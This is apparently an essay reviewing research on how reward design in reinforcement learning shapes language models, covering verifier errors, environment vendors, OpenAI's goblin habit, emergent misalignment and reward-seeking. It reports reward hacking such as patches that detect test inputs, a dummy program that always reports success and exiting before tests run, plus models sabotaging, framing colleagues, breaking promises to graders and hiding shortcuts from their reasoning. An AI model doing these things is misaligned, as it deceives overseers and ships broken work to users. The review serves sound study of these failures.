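*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual version, in which every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If a passing attempt contains a mistake that the model later corrected, training makes both the mistake and the correction more likely.

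Suppose that only one of the two passing attempts fixed the bug. The other added code that detects the test's input and returns the expected answer, so the software is still broken for users. This attempt also gets +1.73, because the verifier checks only whether the tests pass and the formula uses no other information.

Wrong fixes do sometimes pass their tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 recorded attempts that had passed their tests, all from the training data of an open coding agent. Rajan ran each patch next to the correct fix and had a language model review the differences. By this count, 6.9% were wrong fixes. One made an exception for the exact path that the test checked. Another checked for the random numbers used in the test and returned answers from a table written into the patch. The agent learned by imitating these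 attempts rather than by reinforcement learning, but the attempts were included in its training data because they passed the tests.

Even dividing by the standard deviation is a choice that affects which tasks the model learns most from, though few people would call it a decision about what the model should learn. If one attempt in 64 passes, the division raises that attempt's advantage from 0.98 to 7.9, so tasks that the model almost always fails or almost always passes get extra weight. Ettinger and colleagues left the division out when they trained Olmo 3.

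### What people have to decide

For each task, people decide what to ask the model to do, which tools it may use, what counts as success, how to check it and whether to give partial credit. They also decide, for the whole collection, how hard the tasks should be, when to stop using a task and what to penalize.

Much of what outsiders know about how companies make these decisions comes from Barber and Denain's interviews for a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Eighteen people answered their questions, nine on calls and nine in writing. They worked at frontier labs, newer and smaller labs, and startups that build environments.

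Math and coding tasks came first, and the interviewees expected most growth in office work, such as filing an expense report or making a pivot table. For these tasks, companies build copies of real products. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* lists Slack, Salesforce and Gmail among the products copied. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. It gets a structured version of each page and responds with clicks and typing, and a program checks its final answer. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many builders let an AI write a buggy website, which is useless for training.

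The wording of a task can matter as much as the tools. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes scheduling tasks built by the data company Turing. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave the calendar's identifier, but only about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. Somebody who writes tasks in ordinary language is training a model to work out what people mean as well as to operate calendars.

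Teams disagree about what to reward besides a right answer. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between special markers, with the same weight as correctness. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) rewarded only correctness, out of concern that format rewards could discourage the model from exploring. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A comparison showed that this reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result easier to read. An ethnographer could treat this decision much like the ones at CarCorp, because it had a stated reason, it concerned one recognizable behavior, and the company had measured its effect on performance.

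Partial credit helps when the model almost never succeeds. Clay and colleagues tried it on a competition math problem as well as on their film quote. For the math problem, they listed five key parts of the correct solution and had a model give credit for each one it found in an attempt. Making the list required a person who knew the solution, and the list applied only to that problem. But *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which adding up the scores for separate steps encouraged models to pursue highly rewarded steps instead of the solution.

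The right difficulty follows partly from the advantage formula. If every attempt in a group gets the same score, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. When the model passes a task with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains at least one pass and one failure is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 15% in eight attempts and 73% in 64. A task that the model never passes may be impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee would still include a few such tasks, because the model may become able to learn from them later.

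At the other end, a lab might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. At that rate, 94% of groups of eight attempts would still include both passes and failures, so the lab presumably drops the task because harder ones are a better use of computing power.

Designers choose the difficulty band, but which tasks fall inside it depends on the model's current ability, so the set changes during training. At CarCorp, a credit score of 480 was below the cutoff regardless of the model's state.

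### Programs or model judges?

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the mistakes that verifiers make. The three common kinds of verifier tend to fail in different ways:

| Verifier | What it does | Usual mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Compares the final answer with a reference | Rejects right answers | Four common setups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of the reference |
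| Unit tests | Run the model's program | Accept wrong programs | An attacker found a wrong fix that passed on 28.5% of sampled tasks from a popular coding benchmark |
| Model judge | Grades the answer against a reference or a rubric | Accepts wrong answers | Some judges approved an answer that consisted of a single colon |

These are only tendencies. Unit tests that a language model writes, for example, often reject correct programs.

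There is a simple way to compare verifiers if their mistakes are random. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer then shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

On MATH-500, a set of math problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. A model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, so $J$ was about 0.50.

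Some models can learn well with a much lower $J$. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In one arithmetic experiment, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the trained model got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% when the verifier made no mistakes. Model judges have many such weaknesses. When one team trained a model against a judge that tended to approve standard opening phrases, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

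Designers therefore have to choose between a verifier that rejects some correct answers and one that a model can fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers were more accurate on fixed sets of answers but easier to game in training. It recommends rules where they work well, and a combination of rules and a model where rules alone reject too many correct answers. DeepSeek used only rules to score reasoning, after seeing models exploit learned judges. It had no rule for scoring helpfulness, so it used a learned reward. It limited that reward to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because using it for longer led to more reward hacking.

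The audits that Gupta and Joshi collected make it hard to accept the claim in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) that verifiers for math and code are exact. In the paper's experiments, a model judge did no harm when its errors left the ranking of attempts unchanged. This fits the advantage formula, because if a judge scores every attempt in a group 0.2 too high, the mean also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same.

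Some failures have little to do with the rule for judging answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a check can fail because a server broke down, and training may then penalize a correct attempt. An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit the tests that score it. Designers can discard attempts spoiled by infrastructure faults and block the agent's access to the scoring program, but they have to anticipate these problems or discover them in the results.

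### What a verifiable score leaves out

An accurate score can still leave out things people care about. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, accept that this kind of training works for math and code, but argue that the usual scores don't show its drawbacks.

The clearest example is admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess can never do worse than "I don't know". In the group of eight attempts, both an honest "I don't know" and a confident mistake would get −0.58. Designers could subtract a penalty $c$ for each wrong answer. With a probability $q$ of being right, guessing would then pay off only if

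$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 1, the model would do better to guess only when it was more than 50% likely to be right.

Tu and colleagues compared how often models attempted factual questions. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions that both attempted (34.6% compared with 27.5%), but its accuracy on the additional questions was only modest. The pattern was stronger for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The ordinary version left 2,492 questions unanswered and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63, yet their accuracy on the questions both attempted was almost the same. However, a version trained only on worked examples of reasoning left just 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. Tu and colleagues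 also say that these problems are not unique to reinforcement learning.

A score for the final answer also doesn't measure whether the model followed instructions about format or length, or whether it repeated private information in its reasoning. Following such instructions seems to get harder as the reasoning grows longer.

Sometimes the score doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to. When given only the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer on 58% of the problems in MATH-500, but on none from a 2025 competition. The model had probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems in its training data, so a high score on them probably reflects memory in part.

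If a model stops admitting ignorance after training, an ethnographer would have trouble finding the decision behind it, because probably nobody made one. Somebody decided to reward right answers and left every other response, including "I don't know", at zero. Forsythe found something similar in expert systems, which lacked whatever the engineers had not thought to ask about. But an omission only left a gap in an expert system, whereas reinforcement learning can turn one into a learned behavior. The dependence claim may well hold for omissions too, but Tu and colleagues did not test this by training models with a reward for abstaining.

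### A reward redesigned after it failed

Published papers seldom include much about rewards that didn't work. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) is a book organized around them. It is one practitioner's account of training small models on one or a few GPUs, so it is not evidence of frontier practice. But Verma wrote the rewards, watched the runs and gives a reason for each change, so the book reads a little like the field notes of an ethnographer studying their own work.

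One project was a model that answered questions with the help of a search tool. Verma noticed that two versions could be equally accurate even though one searched for its answers and the other relied on memory. The second would presumably fail on anything it hadn't memorized. Verma therefore rewarded good searching as well as right answers:

$$R = F + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M$$

Here $F$ measures how well the answer matches the reference, from 0 to 1, and $G$ measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the passages the model found. The other terms are penalties for using the tool too often ($C$), repeating searches ($D$) and writing malformed commands ($M$). Each $w$ is a weight that Verma chose.

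This worked at first. Around step 500, the model got about 26.8% of the held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score was about 0.50, but its held-out accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the run broke down, with answers hitting the length limit. Verma suspected the limit and doubled it, but the run broke down again by step 1,416. Verma then concluded that the problem was the form of the reward, which gave the model credit for looking like a careful researcher whether or not its answer was right.

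Comparing attempts within a group probably made this worse. If all eight answers to a question are completely wrong, a reward for correctness alone gives no signal. Verma's reward still ranked them, so training strengthened whichever wrong answer looked best supported.

Verma's solution was to make the other terms count only to the extent that the answer was right:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,\big(w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M\big)$$

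The multiplier $F\,\sigma(F)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the hacking stopped.

Verma's argument that a smooth multiplier keeps the new reward differentiable is unconvincing, because this training method never differentiates the reward. A better argument for the multiplier is that it gives a partly right answer part of the bonus. The new reward also cancels the penalties for completely wrong answers, so a failed attempt with fifty searches scores the same as one with two.

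Verma acknowledges that the evidence for the individual parts is also uneven. A run without the multiplier did worse, and a run that rewarded only correctness collapsed into constant searching. But the run without the $G$ term ran out of memory, Verma paused the one without the $C$ term, and the one without the $D$ term hadn't started. One of the largest gains came from changing the environment rather than the reward. When Verma raised the turn limit to four, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points, apparently because the old limit had been cutting the model off partway through harder questions.

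This is good evidence for the correction claim at a small scale, since Verma noticed a behavior, worked out which decision had encouraged it and changed that decision. It also gives some support to the specificity claim, although the behavior was the opposite of what Verma wanted. Both depended on runs small enough to repeat, and on one person knowing why the reward was designed as it was and how the model had behaved in response.

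### Who writes the tasks?

At frontier labs, several companies may share the work that Verma did alone. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. The environment company Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task in training, so a cheap, faulty task can waste more money on computing than it cost to buy.

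Buyers and sellers gave similar prices, which makes the figures more believable. But the evidence comes from interviews rather than observation, and sellers have an interest in saying that quality is hard to achieve. Barber and Denain also expected the market to look quite different within a year.

Investors expect the market to grow. Bespoke Labs, which builds environments, raised $40 million in July 2026. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that its backers include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. AI labs also have their own teams to build environments, partly to avoid paying a vendor's profit margin and partly to keep their priorities secret.

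Some sellers of environments, including Mercor, Surge and Turing, used to provide mainly human-labelled data. One founder said such firms' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project quickly. iMerit's *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms* offers environments with tasks and scoring rubrics written by experts, and the company still sells image and audio annotation on the same website.

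Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. A model might search the web for the solution, or look up a later version of the code with the bug already fixed. One founder said that checking for this takes "many many iterations". In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks and found that 22% could be passed without being solved. Closing one loophole often left others open, which helps explain why checking takes so many rounds.

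A better model also finds more loopholes. Rajan had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 attack 49 coding tasks, and the tests for 22.4% of them accepted a fix that behaved differently from the correct one. When the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked the same tasks, with the tests unchanged, the share rose to 57.8%. Closing the loopholes is difficult. Of the new tests that a language model wrote to close them, 61.9% also rejected the correct fix. The maintainers of one coding benchmark spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks.

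Some of this work resembles the labelling behind supervised systems. Liu's team paid nine people to draw rectangles on each photograph, and labs pay experts for their time in much the same way. In both cases somebody has to check that the workers took care. One researcher told Barber and Denain that contractors may be using a language model to do the work, and a founder said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking what they produce. Reinforcement learning researchers also still use the vocabulary of labelling. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", described its data as about 30,000 prompts "with ground truth labels".

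But a task comes with a test for outputs that don't exist yet, whereas a rectangle is the output the team wants for one photograph, and another person can check it by looking. The model may produce thousands of outputs for a task during training. The task's author has to anticipate what a capable model might try, and the task's quality depends partly on the model that attempts it. Knowledge of the subject still matters, but interviewees also wanted people with long experience of prompting models.

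Task writers also know less about what happens to their work than CarCorp's team or MultiCo's vendor did. CarCorp's team chose the cutoff, trained the model and saw the results within weeks. MultiCo bought its hiring system from a vendor whose staff at least knew what the system was for. When Barber and Denain asked how labs use the environments they buy, one founder couldn't say how much of the use was for reinforcement learning and how much was for producing worked examples.

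This division of labor makes the specificity claim harder to test. The vendor's staff can explain why a verifier accepts one expense report and rejects another, but they may never learn how the verifier affected the model. The lab's staff can see the model but may not have heard the reasoning behind the verifier's decisions. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so vendors also sell the same tasks to several labs. A contractor's idea of a properly filed expense report could then affect several companies' models without anyone at those companies having thought about it.

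## How closely does a model's behavior follow the rewards people designed?

Verma could trace an unwanted behavior in a small model to the form of its reward, partly because the same person had written the reward and watched the runs. Frontier labs rarely publish comparable accounts, and the most complete public example is about goblins.

### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes how it found the cause.

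The company first investigated because users complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in a check of the model's verbal tics. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was especially alarmed.

Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time most of them came from one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. The prompt for this personality, "Nerdy", described a playful, wise mentor who enjoys how strange the world is. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so on average they mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often as other responses did.

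The prompt explained only part of this, so OpenAI also examined the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to the outputs containing either word.

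The training program applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without it. They could also spread through fine-tuning, because the company reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for later training. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further searches found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

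OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction to reduce these mentions.

This is good evidence for the dependence claim, although it is weaker than the evidence O'Brien and colleagues had for their biology filter, because OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without the Nerdy reward. Mentions with and without the prompt would also have risen together if something else in training had favored creature words everywhere. Still, the audit of the reward and the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses both support the claim, and it is unlikely that both are misleading.

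The case only partly supports the specificity claim. OpenAI could trace the goblins back to a decision, made because somebody wanted a playful personality, but nobody could have predicted goblins from that decision. An ethnographer in the meeting where the team designed the Nerdy personality would have many notes about playfulness and probably none about goblins. At CarCorp, by contrast, an observer who heard the team agree on a cutoff of 500 already knew which leads would count as bad. OpenAI also hasn't explained why the habit involved goblins and pigeons rather than, say, wizards or puns.

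OpenAI first measured the habit in November and released another model with it the following spring. A company that trains models in overlapping generations can know the cause of a behavior and still release another model that has it. Like Google's block on the word "gorilla", the instruction in Codex changes the product but not the trained model.

Mentions of goblins are easy to count, which probably helped. Anthropic had less success explaining a behavior that is harder to count. During a cybersecurity exercise that was mistakenly connected to the internet, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet it could see was a simulation. The company calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. Its researchers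 searched their training data and production models back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause. They found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning. If the rewards encouraged the behavior, one would expect such examples to become more frequent during training, but they did not.

Anthropic still made some progress. Adding more environments meant to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. In a simulated replication of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These results give the correction claim some support, even though the specificity claim failed in this case.

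### How an unrewarded habit spreads

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody set out to reward it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits from one generation to the next. For a trait that can be read off a model's outputs, one training update changes the average level $T$ by

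$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Here $s$ is how strongly an output shows the trait, and $\omega$ is the factor by which the update changes that output's probability. The full equation has a second term for traits measured inside the model, where the measurement itself can shift during training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of a model's answers mention a goblin. An update makes each of those answers 18% more likely and every other answer 2% less likely. The covariance is $0.1 \times 1.18 - 0.1 = 0.018$, so the goblin rate rises from 10% to 11.8%. If ten updates in a row raised the odds of a goblin by the same ratio, the rate would reach about 42%.

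This arithmetic is the same whether the reward gave credit for the goblin itself or the most playful answers tended to contain one. Biologists had a similar question about the long-tailed widowbird, whose males have tail feathers half a metre long: did females prefer the long tails themselves, or something else about the males that had them? In a 1982 study, Andersson shortened some males' tails and glued extra feathers onto others, and the males with lengthened tails attracted more mates. The equivalent test for goblins would be to replace the creatures in finished answers with something else and score the answers again. OpenAI reports comparing different answers to the same task, which cannot separate the two explanations.

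Soubki and colleagues also tested a trait that the reward clearly did not target. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggestion from "another person", and the researchers varied how often it was right, from 10% to 90%. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

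The reward was the same in every version of this experiment. The sycophancy depended on how people chose to write the questions, so a team that examined only the reward would have found nothing wrong. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a related result, in which models that saw harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles learned to use the style as a cue. They behaved safely when requests looked like a test and unsafely when they didn't. IBM's team argues that models can learn exploits from a flawed environment even when the reward is correct. Its other examples are less convincing because the reward was arguably at fault. In one, the model could edit the field that held its score, and in another, the reward measured how many words a summary shared with a reference.

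### When the reward contains no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported gains from reinforcement learning with random or even wrong rewards, which casts doubt on designers' usual assumption that the reward explains an improvement. In the results that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Under random rewards, a wrong answer is as likely as a right one to score above the average for its group of answers, so the rewards can't have taught the model any math.

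Nearly three quarters of the comparison run's 29.1-point gain was achievable without its verifier, but an ethnographer who had watched somebody write that verifier would naturally have credited it with the whole gain.

Llama and OLMo 2, by contrast, improved little with random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition. The most likely explanation is that Qwen had already seen much of the test, as Tu and colleagues' truncated problems suggested. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards shift the model from working out answers to retrieving ones it has stored.

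Researchers disagree about why random rewards improve Qwen's math scores. Some suggest that clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, might strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason about math by writing code, which suits these problems. Others reply that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and that some non-Qwen models improve too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links clipping under random rewards to a change in entropy, or how widely the model spreads its choices among tokens. It also reports that Qwen's math models are very sensitive to prompt format, which can change the starting score and so the apparent gain. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

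*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows how much a model's behavior depends on things other than the reward. Researchers gave a version of OLMo 2 strings of random tokens instead of math problems and rewarded it at random. Its final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem. Two starting models also changed by different amounts when trained on identical attempts.

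A random reward is permissive in the biologists' sense, meaning that it lets training bring out something the model acquired in pretraining but doesn't influence what that is. The claim that a model's behavior depends on people's decisions still holds, because somebody chose the pretraining data. But it becomes harder to justify crediting the nearest visible decision, a habit that fieldwork encourages because an ethnographer can only watch the people who are present.

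In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small Qwen model score its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. They differed in the random seed, and half used a second wording of the request for a score. No two models ended up quite alike. One claimed to be Llama-3, another called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and a third learned to announce that its draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and results would vary much less by chance with a precise verifier. But people had made the same decisions for every run within each half, so those decisions can't explain why one model took on the persona of a loyal Party member and another began expressing love for the universe.

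### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Reward hacking may also change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about some ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the misbehavior is much broader than what the training rewarded.

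When the training prompt treated cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but misbehaved less elsewhere. A common interpretation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns that it is the sort of AI that does bad things, while a model that has permission to cheat does not. If that is right, the effect of a reward depends on how the model interprets the rewarded act, and designers can change that interpretation by adding a sentence to the prompt.

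Nobody outside Anthropic could check this on the same model or environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They used four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. They made a set of competitive programming problems vulnerable to three tricks, one of which was to end the program with a success code before the tests could run. The models could earn the main reward by solving a problem or by using a trick.

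When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most of the settings tried. When the models knew about the tricks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two gpt-oss models didn't.

The wider misconduct varied between tests and between training runs. The smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in up to 65% of runs of one test but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a set of general questions. A second model, trained the same way with a different random seed, framed the colleague 39% of the time. Training on the synthetic documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made two of the four models more misaligned, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own models. When Golechha and colleagues varied the instructions about cheating, permitting it did not clearly reduce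 misconduct, and the highest rates on two of the tests came from models trained with altered instructions.

Differences in scoring may explain some of the disagreement. Golechha and colleagues used a stricter judge because the original one had counted confused or garbled answers from weaker models as evil. They also suspect that three tricks are easy to memorize, so the models may have learned them without learning to represent themselves as cheaters.

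Other researchers tested that suspicion, in effect, by training gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, on a much more varied set of hackable coding tasks. They used reinforcement learning alone and left the models to discover the tricks. Gpt-oss often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and once replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on new coding tasks, yet they showed almost no misconduct on the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. When the researchers added a prompt partway through training that called reward hacking profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable, cheating dropped briefly and then rose again.

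Rewarding a loophole reliably produces a model that uses loopholes. Whether it produces anything worse seems to depend on the model, the text it was trained on beforehand and details of the reward training. The link between a flawed verifier and a model that frames its colleagues is sensitive in Woodward's sense, and someone who knew only about the verifier could not have predicted which of these models would do it.

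One of those details was the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting version. Golechha and colleagues trained versions of two Olmo models with the penalty set to 0 and to 0.02. All of them cheated, but with the penalty the models more often wrote reasoning about an honest solution and then cheated anyway. The comparison covers only a few runs, but if the result holds up, a setting engineers normally use to keep training stable also affects whether a model's written reasoning reveals its cheating.

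### Do models learn to please the grader?

A model that does what its users want and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave the same when the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed too.

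They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. If $R$ is how often a copy writes in that style, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for}),$$

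which is positive if the model sides with the grader. The researchers needed the opposing party because in early trials models had assumed that anything one authority liked, the others would like as well. To avoid giving the models an example to imitate, they wrote the documents about what graders reward and never about how an AI responds. They also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, and it identified the right one.

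Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
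|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty, however, made the model keep its word. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

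In these experiments, the researchers kept the reward the same for both copies and changed only the documents about it, which were false. The classifier at CarCorp did not represent the analysts or what they hoped to sell. A model that can represent its grader may respond to its representation of what people decided, even when that representation is wrong. Its behavior would follow the designers' rewards very closely, but would follow their wishes only as long as the rewards matched them.

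It is unclear how general this effect is. The results come from a single training run, mostly on coding tasks, and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find it. Olmo 3 is weaker than o3, so it may not have learned enough about graders for the effect to appear.

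The variety of the training may also matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favors strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which a habit of reasoning about the reward can start out extremely rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough.

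A simplified calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, and each update that rewards either one makes it 1.1 times as common. After 100 updates in a single environment, both have grown equally, so the trick is still 100 times as common. If the 100 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets ten updates and grows by a factor of 2.6. The general strategy gets all 100 and grows by a factor of almost 14,000, which makes it about 50 times as common as any one trick.

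Labs buy varied environments because they want models that are good at many things. If the prediction is right, this variety also makes a model more likely to attend to its grader. Varied training of gpt-oss and Kimi produced something more like a collection of separate tricks than a general drive for reward, which counts somewhat against the prediction. But almost all of those tasks involved software, so they may not have been varied enough.

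### Is an unnoticed error a human choice?

Developers sometimes train a model on a signal they didn't intend. One such mistake is to let the reward depend on the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. If that reward penalizes shortcuts, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving its shortcuts out of the reasoning, and developers would find it harder to tell what it intended.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes such errors at Anthropic. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) A technical fault exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and the same fault had already affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate fault had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes. Anthropic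 had also trained the still earlier Opus 4 with its reasoning exposed, apparently because the company wasn't clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

Some of these errors are closer to deliberate decisions than others. With Opus 4, people seem to have left open a question they could have settled. The faults that affected Opus 4.6 look like accidents, but an error is harder to call an accident when the company had already found a similar one and not changed its procedures enough to catch the next. Redwood Research thinks a modest check would have caught the larger fault. If somebody who knew what to look for had read 100 randomly chosen inputs to the reward, the chance of missing a fault that affected 8% of inputs would have been $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller fault affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same check would have missed it at least 99% of the time.

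The dependence claim covers errors because it doesn't require anyone to have intended anything. The presence claim is about decisions, so it doesn't fit errors well. Seaver's engineers could have given reasons for their decisions, but nobody at Anthropic could have given a reason for exposing the reasoning in 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes, because nobody had meant to do it.

The error may still trace back to decisions about how carefully to review environments and whose job that was. Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. An ethnographer could find out whether that is true, and managers presumably had reasons for arranging the work as they did. Those reasons would explain why an error got through, but not what the model learned from it. A mistake in a different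 line of code could have got through for the same reasons and had a completely different effect.

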